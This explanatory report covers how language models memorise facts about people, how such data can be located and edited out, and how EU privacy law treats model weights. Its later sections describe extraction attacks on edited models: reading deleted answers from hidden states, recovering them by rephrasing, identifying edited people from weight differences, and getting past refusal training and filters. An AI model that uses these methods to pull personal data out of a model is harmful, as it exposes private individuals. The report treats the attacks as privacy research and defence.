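score = [NLL(generic) − NLL(person)] − average of [NLL(generic) − NLL(similar name)]

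where "generic" is a sentence about "this person". The table applies the formula to Vinkelaar's birthplace with made-up numbers. It leaves out the part of the NLL that comes from the name itself, which is the same for every place.

| Place | NLL: generic | NLL: Vinkelaar | NLL: similar names | Generic correction only | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delft | 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
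| Paris | 5 | 7 | 7 | −2 | 0 |

Amsterdam is the model's most likely answer, and it still ranks first after the generic correction. But Amsterdam is just as likely after similar names, so its final score indicates a guess. Delft ranks first in the final score because it is about seven times as likely after Vinkelaar's name as after similar names (e² ≈ 7.4).

The generic sentence makes no difference to the score. Staufer gives the two corrections equal weight, so NLL(generic) cancels out, and the score is the average NLL for similar names minus the NLL for the person. How well the score works therefore depends on how good the similar names are.

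### Results for 200 people

Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, on 200 people from Wikidata. The tests covered the five most common properties: occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship. Half of the people had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the length, page views and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles.

In every model, memorisation rates were much higher for well-known people than for lesser-known people. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the rates were 38.8% and 22.4%. The table shows results for lesser-known people in nine of the models.

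| Model | Memorisation rate | People with nothing memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 31 of 100 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.9% | 46 |

The paper describes the rate both as the share of wordings that put a true value first and as a stricter test that all 11 wordings must pass. The share of wordings fits the results better, since so few people had nothing memorised about them. If one successful wording were enough, the rate for well-known people in LLaMA 3.1 8B would exceed 80%, but a lucky guess is also more likely in 11 attempts.

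Staufer reports that memorisation increases with model size, but the table supports this only in part. The smallest model did worst, but the larger LLaMA and Mistral models scored below the smaller LLaMA and Mistral models. Staufer suspects that the developers of Mistral Small filtered or deduplicated its training data. The lead of the true value over the best false one did tend to grow with size, so larger models may hold about as many of these facts but with more certainty.

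Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, so the sample could not have included someone like Vinkelaar. The gap between the two groups suggests that rates would be even lower for private people, but the study did not test this.

### An audit of people outside Wikidata

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) asked 303 adults living in 19 EU countries to enter their names, choose three of 50 features, and judge whether the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were right.

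Chat services don't show the probability a model assigns to an arbitrary sentence, so the researchers instead gave GPT-4o fragments such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and asked it to complete the last word. For each feature, they used five wordings and ended the fragments with either the first two letters of the participant's true answer or one of 20 random two-letter beginnings. They then ranked the completions mainly by how often each appeared.

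Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct, but the rate varied enormously by feature.

| Feature | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |

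The study's main finding is that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 features. One of these is "number of people killed", for which the right answer was presumably zero for all eight people who chose it. Another is "awards received", which only three people chose. Most of the other nine have few possible answers, one very common answer, or a strong link to the person's name.

Much of this looks like guessing. Accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was no higher for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%), although a rare name should identify its owner more clearly.

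Staufer and Morehouse give two reasons to think that guessing is not the whole explanation. One is that accuracy was 60.8% for information participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% for the rest. But this comparison mixes features that are easy and hard to guess. Participants said their gender was online in 87% of cases and their occupation in 83%, but GPT-4o could usually infer gender from a first name and almost never got occupation right.

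Their other reason is that GPT-4o was also fairly accurate for less common traits, such as blue eyes, where always answering "brown" would fail. The two-letter hints may explain this. The random hints always contained a vowel, so "bl", "br" or "gr" could appear only as the start of a participant's true answer. A model could therefore complete "eye color is bl" with "blue" without having any information about the person.

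Dates of birth are a better test, because the chance of guessing a full date is less than one in 35,000. GPT-4o achieved a precision of at least 0.83 on the birth dates of 100 celebrities, but was right for only two of the 44 participants who chose this feature. Half of the 44 said their date of birth was online. The comparison is imperfect because participants checked their own dates, while the celebrities' dates were scored by an automatic test that accepted close matches. Still, GPT-4o seems to have learned few precise facts about most of these people. It dates from 2024, so newer models may have learned more.

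The evidence is weakest for the data that people most want to protect. In a separate survey, respondents were most worried about models producing their phone number, residence or medical conditions. But fewer than 3% of participants in the audit chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions right.

### Why a private person is harder to represent

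A model has few chances to learn a fact that its training data seldom mentions. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* found that accuracy rose when a name and a fact appeared together more often and closer together. It combines frequency and distance in a score. Each time the pair appears, it adds 1 if the name and the fact begin within 10 characters of each other, 0.5 at 11 to 20, 0.25 at 21 to 50, and less beyond that. In "Teodora Vinkelaar was born in Delft", the distance is 30 characters, so the sentence adds 0.25. If the training data had two documents about her and each used this sentence once, her total would be 0.5. A celebrity with 1,000 such sentences would score 250.

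**Split names.** The model also has to recognise that a sequence of tokens is one person's name. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Every vocabulary split more than 95% of the names into several tokens. For example, "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee".

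The split affects some groups more than others. Among the more common names, 64.8% of those associated with White men were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Name frequency and length explained only part of the differences by gender and ethnicity.

Nayeem and Rafiei then compared single-token names with otherwise similar names of two or three tokens. The hidden states differed systematically, for example in how strongly they favoured words like "excellent" when the prompt concerned a fellowship applicant. This shows that the difference persists inside the model, but the researchers did not test recall of facts. They also warn that differences in training exposure could contribute. Splitting a name does not prevent recall, since models can learn to recognise famous names made of several tokens, but they have far fewer examples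 to learn from when the name is rare.

If two private people have the same name, the model attaches facts about both to the same tokens, and only the surrounding text can distinguish them. If a private person has the same name as a famous one, the model may attribute the famous person's life to the private person. The same kind of confusion appeared inside the model when the readout gave the actor Barry Sobel the attributes of a rabbi with the same surname.

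In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) show that this can also affect a model's answers. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures, then asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. Some texts left these details out, mentioning only, for instance, that the person had joined a community choir, so the correct label was "cannot determine".

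OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna often filled in missing details about a person with what it remembered about a celebrity of the same name. It assigned the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same text had an invented name, and the celebrity's age bracket 14.9 points more often. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against a reference work would not have revealed the mistake. Corresponding tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not show this effect. When the text contradicted the celebrity's details, none of the three models used the remembered ones. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure eliminated the problem in GPT-5.6 Luna.

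### Can ranking separate knowledge from guesses and inventions?

WikiMem's ranking should filter out most made-up answers. If a model has no information about Vinkelaar, Delft is no more likely to rank first than any of the 100 other places, so it would do so only about once in 101 attempts. The comparison with similar names should remove guesses based on the surname, because a model that links one Dutch-looking surname to Delft should do the same for others.

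There is some evidence that WikiMem's name comparison helps separate memorised facts from guesses based on names. Staufer and Morehouse tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on the same well-known people with both WikiMem and their newer method, which corrects only for a generic person. The newer method counted gender as memorised in 53.9% of wordings, compared with 5.6% for WikiMem. We would expect this gap if the model mostly infers gender from first names. WikiMem's figure for birthplace, which is harder to infer, was 77.0%. But the methods also differ in other ways, including the two-letter hints, and Staufer suspects that safety training contributed to the low result for gender.

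The correction works only if the similar names lead the model to the same guesses as the real name. "Enaj" does not look like a woman's name, and a scrambled "Vinkelaar" may not look Dutch. The model would then favour Dutch towns more strongly for the real name, and WikiMem could count that guess as memory. The false answers make this worse, because they come from people all over the world. If few of the 100 places are Dutch, Delft may come first because it is in the right country. A fairer test would compare Vinkelaar with invented people with convincing Dutch names, and Delft with other Dutch towns of similar size.

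For celebrities, the correction may remove too much. A model can recognise a famous person from a misspelled name, as the entity cell for Barack Obama showed, so subtracting the score for the misspelled name can also subtract real knowledge.

The ranking also detects only accurate information. If the model linked Vinkelaar to the details of a namesake from Rotterdam, WikiMem would record her birthplace as not memorised, even though the model would keep producing a false statement about her. Because the ranking compares a fixed list of answers, Delft can rank first even if the model never generates it.

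Staufer and Morehouse also tried to identify guesses by their inconsistency. They defined a model's confidence as how strongly its completions converged on one answer. Confidence was generally higher for celebrities than for 100 invented names. But many models repeated the same wrong answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. Most models did this for people who do not exist, so consistency is not good evidence of a learned association. Ministral 8B was the exception, with almost no confidence in any answer about the invented people.

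### Has anyone tested the key-value account on private individuals?

None of the studies of model internals tests the key-value account on private individuals. The main experiments on knowledge neurons, causal tracing, linear maps, entity cells and editing used public figures, places and companies. The audits that covered lesser-known and private people examined only the models' outputs.

Some of this account probably applies to ordinary people too. Vinkelaar's name passes through the same feed-forward layers as Vermeer's, and those layers perform the same arithmetic on it. But the finding that a person's attributes are already present in the hidden state at the end of the name may not apply. The linear maps were unreliable even for the parents of well-known people, and entity cells appeared for only some celebrities. A model that has seen a name twice may have formed no distinct representation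 of that person.

Testing this is difficult because many of a model's correct answers about private people would be guesses, and causal tracing cannot distinguish those from stored facts. Researchers would first need a model with public training data and a group of people who appear in that data only a few times. They could then pick facts that are hard to guess, such as full dates of birth, and keep only those that the model links more strongly to the real person than to invented people with similar names. If any facts remained, they could look for the neurons involved.

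The closest evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on biographies of invented people, so the models could not have guessed the facts from outside knowledge. But these people appeared often in the training data, and the researchers probed hidden states without tracing the facts to particular feed-forward neurons.

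## Can personal data be found in the weights and removed?

Most attempts to remove personal data from language models concern email addresses, phone numbers and names. Researchers can search the training text for these strings and check whether the model still reproduces them. Teodora Vinkelaar's birthplace is harder to target because it is an association between a person and a place, which the model could express in any wording. A model that has been stopped from reciting the newsletter may still answer "Delft" when asked where she was born.

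### Finding the neurons behind a memorised text

Nobody knows which weights hold a given piece of training text, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has found them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two tests to get around this problem.

In the first, the researchers planted the information themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent for the models' training data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons and trained only the values of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested how well five localisation methods could identify the altered neurons. The table shows the share each method found when the researchers had altered 0.1% of the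 neurons.

| How the method picks neurons | GPT-2 XL, naming 0.1% | GPT-2 XL, naming 0.5% | Pythia 6.9B, naming 0.1% | Pythia 6.9B, naming 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns an on-off switch for each neuron | 48% | 68% | 46% | 82% |
| Learns a dimmer for each neuron | 35% | 70% | 49% | 71% |
| Integrated gradients | 14% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| Switches neurons off one at a time | 14% | 32% | not tested | not tested |
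| Size of each neuron's contribution | 8% | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

All five methods did far better than chance. Integrated gradients, the technique that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, missed most of the altered neurons in both models. Even the best methods found only about half of them when they selected exactly as many neurons as the researchers had altered. The test may also be easier than real cases, because ordinary training changes every weight in the model, including those in attention.

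The second test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 of them for each of two Pythia models. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. The set for GPT-2 XL had 105 passages, seven of which contained contact details, such as a journalist's email address. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method picked for one passage, then checked whether the model had lost the ability to reproduce that passage but could still reproduce the others.

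Switching a neuron off can erase a passage only if the model was using that neuron. Hase and colleagues found that rewriting weights, by contrast, can change an answer even when the edit is made in the wrong layer.

In Pythia 6.9B, the best method stopped the model from reproducing 57.7% of a memorised passage's tokens by switching off 0.5% of the neurons, or about 80 per layer. That is a lot of neurons for removing only part of a 48-token passage. Every method also stopped the model from reproducing parts of other memorised passages. The passages therefore do not seem to be confined to small sets of neurons, although some neurons clearly matter more to a given passage than others.

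### Switching off "privacy neurons"

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, applied the idea of knowledge neurons to personal data. They trained the base version of BERT on emails from the energy company Enron and selected 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. The score for knowledge neurons covers only one token, so they added up each neuron's effect on every token of a phone number. They then listed the highest-scoring neurons for each phone number and set to zero the 200 neurons, out of 36,864, that appeared most often among these.

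The measure used was exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true phone number among all possible numbers. With a million candidates, a number in first place has an exposure of about 20, and one in 1,000th place has an exposure of about 10. Exposure drops by one point each time the rank doubles, such as from 10th place to 20th.

Average exposure fell from 15.7 to 9.8, meaning the true numbers ranked about 60 times further down the list. The model's perplexity on other emails barely changed, rising from 3.07 to 3.11. But a BERT model not trained on the emails had an exposure of only 1.6, so the edited model still contained a good deal of information about the numbers.

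Several further results make the method look weaker as a way of finding where the numbers are:

- Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered exposure from 15.5 to 12.5, just over half of the reduction that the chosen neurons achieved.
- The emails introduced a set of phone numbers with "Contact me at". With that prompt, exposure fell by 2.75 points. With "My phone number is", it fell by 0.45, and with "You can call me at", by 0.2.
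- For 1,000 phone numbers, the researchers switched off 2,000 neurons. Exposure fell only from 8.3 to 8.0, while perplexity rose to 3.81.

Wu and colleagues present the second result as evidence of robustness because exposure fell with every prompt they tried, but the differences suggest that the edit mainly disrupted a familiar sequence of words. They also report a small improvement for people's names, from 1.21 to 1.15, but the formula they give for that score cannot produce a number above 1, so the change is hard to interpret.

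In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the on-off switches that did best in Chang and colleagues' tests. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the switches, aiming to make the model worse at predicting personal details, keep it good at predicting other text, and switch off as few neurons as possible. They tested this on two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, using the Enron emails and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

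This study tests both verbatim memorisation and association. For the judgments, the researchers tested verbatim memorisation by prompting with the text that came before the personal detail. For the emails, they tested association with prompts such as "the email address of [name] is". In the larger model, accuracy on personal details in the judgments fell from 63.3% to 20.0%, and accuracy on other text fell from 80.0% to 74.7%. On the emails, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 17.7% for personal details and from 67.1% to 63.2% for other text.

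The neurons were spread almost evenly across the layers, with a much higher share in feed-forward layers than in attention. Bringing accuracy on personal details close to zero took about 3.5% of all neurons, but accuracy on other text began to fall once the share passed 2%.

The overlap between neurons is more worrying for someone like Vinkelaar. Two sets of dates depended on largely the same neurons, while dates and names shared fewer. The neurons therefore seem to differ by type of information rather than by person. Using them to remove Vinkelaar's birthplace would probably also remove many other people's, much as erasing the "place of birth" neurons did in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

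### Pushing a word down the ranking

An editor can also leave a neuron switched on and change which words it promotes. For example, the editor picks neurons that promote the tokens of a leaked email address and changes their values until those tokens drop below a chosen rank in the model's output.

In the worked example about Vermeer, the first neuron's value is (0, 0, 0.5). Subtracting 0.6 times the unembedding vector for Delft, (0, 1, 1), changes it to (0, −0.6, −0.1). After "Vermeer was born in", Delft's score falls from 3.5 to −0.1, which puts it last. The scores for "paint" and Paris stay at 1 and 0.5 because their vectors are orthogonal to Delft's.

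But this neuron also responds weakly to any text where a place name should come next. In those texts, Delft's score falls from 2.5 to 1.3, below Paris at 1.5. The edit makes the model less likely to mention Delft in texts that have nothing to do with Vermeer.

This matters less for an unusual fragment of an email address than for the name of a city, because few other texts use the fragment. The method therefore suits strings better than associations such as a birthplace. The editor must also know exactly which tokens to suppress.

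### Replacing a string with a dummy

The most effective results so far come from *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025). This method changes the feed-forward layers throughout the network, without trying to find a small set of weights, so that the model produces a placeholder instead of the real data. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers give the model 200 tokens of training text that came before an email address, phone number or web address, and keep the cases where the model recites the string.
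2. For each case, they adjust the final hidden state until the model would output a dummy, such as "mail@domain.com".
3. They estimate how much each layer should contribute to the change. If xˡ is the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer l, and xᴸ is the final hidden state, the layer's share is xˡ·xᴸ divided by the total of these dot products over the layers.
4. They rewrite each layer's output matrix with the formula from MEMIT, so that it supplies its share of the new hidden state.

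The researchers tested the method on GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J reproduced before and after editing. GRACE adds a new component to the model instead of rewriting its weights.

| Familiar text in the prompt | Before editing | Private Memorization Editing | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 |
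| 100 tokens | 476 | 1 | 1 | 386 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

GRACE worked only with the 200-token prompts that the researchers had used for editing, so an attacker could get around it by using a shorter prompt. MEMIT matched the new method on email addresses but did worse on web addresses. With 200-token prompts, 16 of 168 web addresses still leaked after MEMIT, compared with two after the new method.

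Ruzzetti and colleagues then edited out everything GPT-J had leaked, all at once. Across all types of data and prompt lengths, the number of successful extractions fell from over 2,000 to 5, or to 20 with MEMIT. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely rose, from 10.88 to 10.89. On one version of a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it rose from 5.96 to 6.48. The edited model did not leak any correct personal data that the original had not leaked.

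The edits target verbatim strings, but the researchers also tried prompts that gave only a person's name and asked for the data. GPT-J answered 114 of these correctly before editing and none afterwards. This is encouraging, though GPT-J answered few such prompts even before editing, and many email addresses can be guessed from the name. Changing how the model chose its next token made no significant difference, but the researchers left repeated attempts and more complex methods to future work. They also did not check whether the real addresses remained readable in the hidden states.

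The method needs a string to search for and the training text, which a developer has but an outside user of the model usually does not. Ruzzetti and colleagues point out that not all private information looks like an email address or phone number, and that this kind of editing cannot handle secrets that depend on context. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025), a more general comparison, found that most earlier ways of removing memorised data involve a trade-off between speed and effectiveness.

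### Recovering a deleted answer

A model may still compute an answer that it no longer outputs. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested this with questions that GPT-J answered correctly, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. They used ROME to make the model output "dummy" instead, then tried to recover the original answer.

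Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. Someone trying to break into an account can test several passwords, and someone harassing a person can write to several addresses. The researchers also consider a person who has asked a company to delete their work address, and who might not accept that it is gone if the model still reliably produces it in a short list.

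One attack multiplied the hidden states in intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix and collected the words that stood out. In one example, "Spain" was among the top words in the middle layers but disappeared before the final layer. This kind of attack recovered up to 38% of the deleted answers with 20 candidate answers, and 18% with one. The other attack, which needed no access to the hidden states, rephrased the question and recovered up to 29%.

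Patil and colleagues then compared several goals for the edit. The table shows results for ROME on CounterFact. The first column of percentages gives results for the more successful of two ways of reading the hidden states.

| Goal of the edit | Recovered from hidden states | Recovered by rephrasing | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 38% | 29% | 3.8 points |
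| Make the true answer unlikely | 25% | 23% | 8.7 points |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20% | 9.6 points |
| Make no word stand out, in the intermediate layers as well | 2% | 28% | 6.3 points |
| Make the true answer unlikely in several wordings | 61% | 29% | 6.2 points |

Most editing research uses ROME to replace a true fact with a false one, and here that left the true answer almost completely exposed. This fits the other evidence that ROME hides old facts rather than erasing them. The fourth edit nearly stopped the answer from being recovered from the intermediate layers, but it made no difference when the question was rephrased. When MEMIT was used with the same goal as the fourth edit, 39% of the answers could still be recovered from the hidden states.

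No goal in the table protected well against rephrasing. Training the edit on several wordings protected those exact wordings but not new ones. Editing more aggressively reduced leakage, but the model then lost 27.8 points of accuracy on neighbouring facts.

Some of the recovered answers could be guesses. A list of 20 words that fit "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" would probably include "Spain" even if the model had never read about the university. Similarly, a list of 20 Dutch towns might include Delft by chance. Patil and colleagues do not compare their results with those from a model that had never learned the facts. The facts were also public and had single-token answers, and the attacker had to know what to ask, though an attacker who knows Vinkelaar's name can easily ask where she was born.

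### Revealing whom an edit was about

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, receives requests to delete data about 100 people, and publishes an edited version. Anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Sun and colleagues found that this difference can reveal whose data the developer edited.

A ROME edit changes the layer's weights by ΔW, which is a column, r (the change to the layer's output), multiplied by a row, kᵀC⁻¹. Here k is the coefficient vector at the end of the subject's name, and C summarises ordinary text. Every row of ΔW is therefore a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, which doesn't depend on the answer that the developer wanted to remove. Anyone can estimate C from public text, and k is nearly the same for a given name in any question, so the weight change can be used to identify the name.

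Editing facts about many people at once does not hide who those people are. With MEMIT, each row of ΔW is a mixture of all the edited subjects' fingerprints, and there are normally as many independent fingerprints as edits.

Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker had the weights from before and after editing, a list of candidate names that included the edited ones, and a list of possible questions. On CounterFact, they identified more than 99% of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B, in batches of 10 to 100 edits. For GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was at least 93%. They could also narrow down which question each edit concerned, then get the answer from the original model. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the deleted answer was the first candidate in 32% of cases and among the top 20 in 74%. On a second dataset, zsRE, these figures were 7% and 42%.

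The original model already contained the answers, but the edit reveals which ones somebody wanted removed. A private person has some protection because their name has to be on the attacker's list of names to check, but that is little help against an attacker who already suspects that a particular person asked for deletion.

**Disguising the edit.** Sun and colleagues propose mixing in the fingerprints of real but unrelated subjects, or decoys. For a single edit, they replace k in part of the ROME formula with k̃ = k + αd, where d is the decoy's coefficient vector, scaled to the same length as k, and α sets the strength of the disguise:

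ΔW = r·k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by k still gives r, so the edit has the same effect on the intended subject. But each row is now a multiple of k̃ᵀC⁻¹ and points to a mixture of the two names.

The researchers tested this on 100 edits to Llama 3, ranking all candidate names by how well they matched the weight change. A perfect attack would put the edited subjects in the first 100 places, with an average rank of 50.5. For MEMIT, the average was 50.8 without the disguise and 394 with α = 5, and the edits still worked as well as before. At α = 7, the success rate of AlphaEdit fell from 94% to 46%.

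The disguise can also affect what the model says about the decoys. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k and d are orthogonal unit vectors, the decoy's output changes by α·r. At α = 5, that is five times the change for the intended subject. C reduces this effect in a real model, but Sun and colleagues found that false statements about the decoys gradually increased from α = 3. Protecting Vinkelaar this way could therefore make the model less accurate about someone who never asked for an edit.

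### Detecting and undoing an edit

Someone who has only the edited model can also often recover the answer that the edit inserted. Youssef and colleagues, who reversed ROME edits by removing the largest components of the edited matrix, also tried to read the new answer from that matrix. They trained one layer of the model on 600 edited matrices with known answers, then tested it on matrices it had not seen. The model produced the inserted answer in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. For types of facts not in the training set, accuracy ranged from 87% for Qwen to nearly 100% for GPT-2 XL. The researchers could also use the largest components to tell edited matrices from unedited ones.

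Their aim was to protect users from malicious edits, such as misinformation planted in a model that someone then shares online. Being able to spot and undo an edit helps with that, but it is a weakness when the edit was meant to delete personal data. If the developer had replaced "Delft" with a dummy answer, that answer would reveal little, but undoing the edit might bring "Delft" back.

Reversal removes inserted answers more reliably than it restores the original ones. In Llama 3, the setting that restored 80% of the original answers left the inserted answer in place in about 6% of cases, and the model gave some other answer in the remaining 14% or so. These tests used well-known facts, so they do not show how often reversal would restore a fact that the model had learned from two web pages.

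### Open weights, filters and cleaner training data

These attacks matter most for models with published weights. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can read its hidden states, compare versions or try to undo an edit. They can also keep the old version, which later edits don't change. Editing an open model mainly protects people from users who download the new version and use it as intended.

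A company that offers a model only through a service has much more control, because it can replace the old version for everyone and users cannot see the weights or hidden states. However, in Patil and colleagues' tests with ROME, rephrased questions still recovered between 10% and 29% of the deleted answers, depending on the dataset and the goal of the edit. Some services also report the probabilities of possible next words. Using these probabilities from the versions before and after ten edits to Llama 3, Sun and colleagues identified 96% of the edited subjects when the edits were made with MEMIT and 76% with AlphaEdit. With 100 edits, the figures were 68% and 45%. A company can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old version and not reporting detailed probabilities.

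A service can also filter the model's output. A filter that blocks any reply linking Vinkelaar to Delft does not affect what the model writes about Vermeer, and the company can fix it in minutes if it goes wrong. But the filter may miss indirect answers, such as "the city where Vermeer was born". The company also has to keep a record of what to block, which could mean storing the facts that Vinkelaar wants deleted. Wu and colleagues object that blocking words leaves the underlying problem in the model. Training a model to refuse has a similar weakness, since carefully designed prompts can still get around it, as Patil and colleagues note.

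If a model is offered as a service, a filter is probably the better immediate way to keep it from revealing one person's birthplace, because a filter is more precise than any of the edits. An edit could add some protection if the filter fails or the weights leak. A filter offers little protection for an open model, since anyone running the model can remove the filter.

Leaving the data out of training is more thorough than either approach. If a developer removes the newsletter and the school page before training, the model cannot learn the association from them, so an attacker has nothing to recover. However, the developer has to find every copy, and this works only for models that have not been trained yet. Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive.

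Removing personal details from training text can also make a model worse. Chen and colleagues compared their switches with training the small GPT-Neo on court judgments from which the personal details had been removed. Accuracy on personal details fell from 31.9% to 19.5% with the cleaned text and 18.1% with the switches. But the model trained on cleaned text did much worse on other text, at 37.7% instead of 50.2%. It did generate the memorised strings less readily, scoring 0.27% on that measure, compared with 0.83% for the switches.

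Another option is to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights and adds noise to hide the remaining effect. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the exposure of phone numbers to 3.1, compared with 9.8 when neurons were switched off. But perplexity was 5.43 instead of 3.11, and training took almost twice as long as usual.

Even after the text was cleaned, the small GPT-Neo had 19.5% accuracy on personal details that the text no longer contained. Some of its correct answers may come from earlier training, but others are probably guesses from context, which deleting a stored fact would not prevent.

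## Does a model that can state facts about a person contain personal data in law?

If Teodora Vinkelaar asks a developer to delete her birthplace, the developer's duties depend partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data. Her rights cover the training text and the model's inputs and outputs either way, but they cover the model itself only if the weights contain personal data. European authorities have taken opposite positions on whether weights do.

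### Personal data and the rights that come with it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody could distinguish them from others by means reasonably likely to be used. The EU's Court of Justice excludes means that are illegal or would take disproportionate effort. Vinkelaar's birthplace is personal data in the newsletter and on the school page, even though it has been published.

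The GDPR gives her three rights that matter here:

- **Access** (Article 15): she can find out what data an organisation holds about her and get a copy.
- **Rectification** (Article 16): she can have inaccurate data corrected.
- **Erasure** (Article 17): she can have data deleted on certain grounds, for example if the organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

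Classifying a model as personal data would also affect people who never hear from the person the data describes. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that anyone who uploads, downloads or shares such a model would need a legal basis. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

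### Hamburg: the weights hold patterns of language

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. In its example, a model splits a woman's name, Mia Müller, into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about her. The weights record how tokens relate to one another, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). The authority regards this as information about language.

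The authority then compares the weights with things that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these is a targeted link to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. Tokens and the relationships between them, it argues, do not link to anyone in this way, so they do not "relate" to anyone. If that is right, it makes no difference how easily somebody could extract a fact.

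It follows that storing the model does not count as processing Vinkelaar's data, that she has no right to have the weights changed, and that a company may use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully. But she keeps her rights over the training data and the model's inputs and outputs.

The token argument fits the network's input better than its internal processing, because the early layers combine the fragments of a name. The authority also says that the learned knowledge is in the "embeddings", the vectors that represent tokens, but in GPT-2 the early feed-forward layers supplied most of the information about a subject. The weights link a whole name to particular facts, at least for famous people. The authority's description may be more accurate for private people, whose dates of birth GPT-4o almost never got right.

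The paper also claims that nobody can adjust specific parameters without putting the whole model at risk. The authority cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the chatbot could then talk about little else. That was a strong intervention, so it is weak evidence about the effects of small ones. ROME rewrote single facts in GPT-J with modest damage to neighbouring facts. The claim is more accurate for thousands of edits, which have ruined several models.

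As a fallback, the authority suggests that extraction attacks could require disproportionate effort, or even be illegal in Germany. It argues that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence, and that checking this takes skill, time and access to the training text. This is reasonable for obscure strings, but anyone can get a celebrity's date of birth by asking a chatbot, and Vinkelaar's neighbours can tell that "Delft" is correct without the training data.

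Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. Germany's federal commissioner instead emphasised, when opening a consultation on AI models, that they can reproduce personal information from their training data "verbatim and meaningfully" (BfDI, 2025).

### The European Data Protection Board: can anyone get the data out?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national authorities. In 2024, the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer was no, and authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

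- that somebody could extract their data directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain their data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, taking into account cost, time, available technology and who has access. A public model needs to withstand more attempts than one that only employees can use, because nobody knows how many people will try to extract data or what methods they will use.

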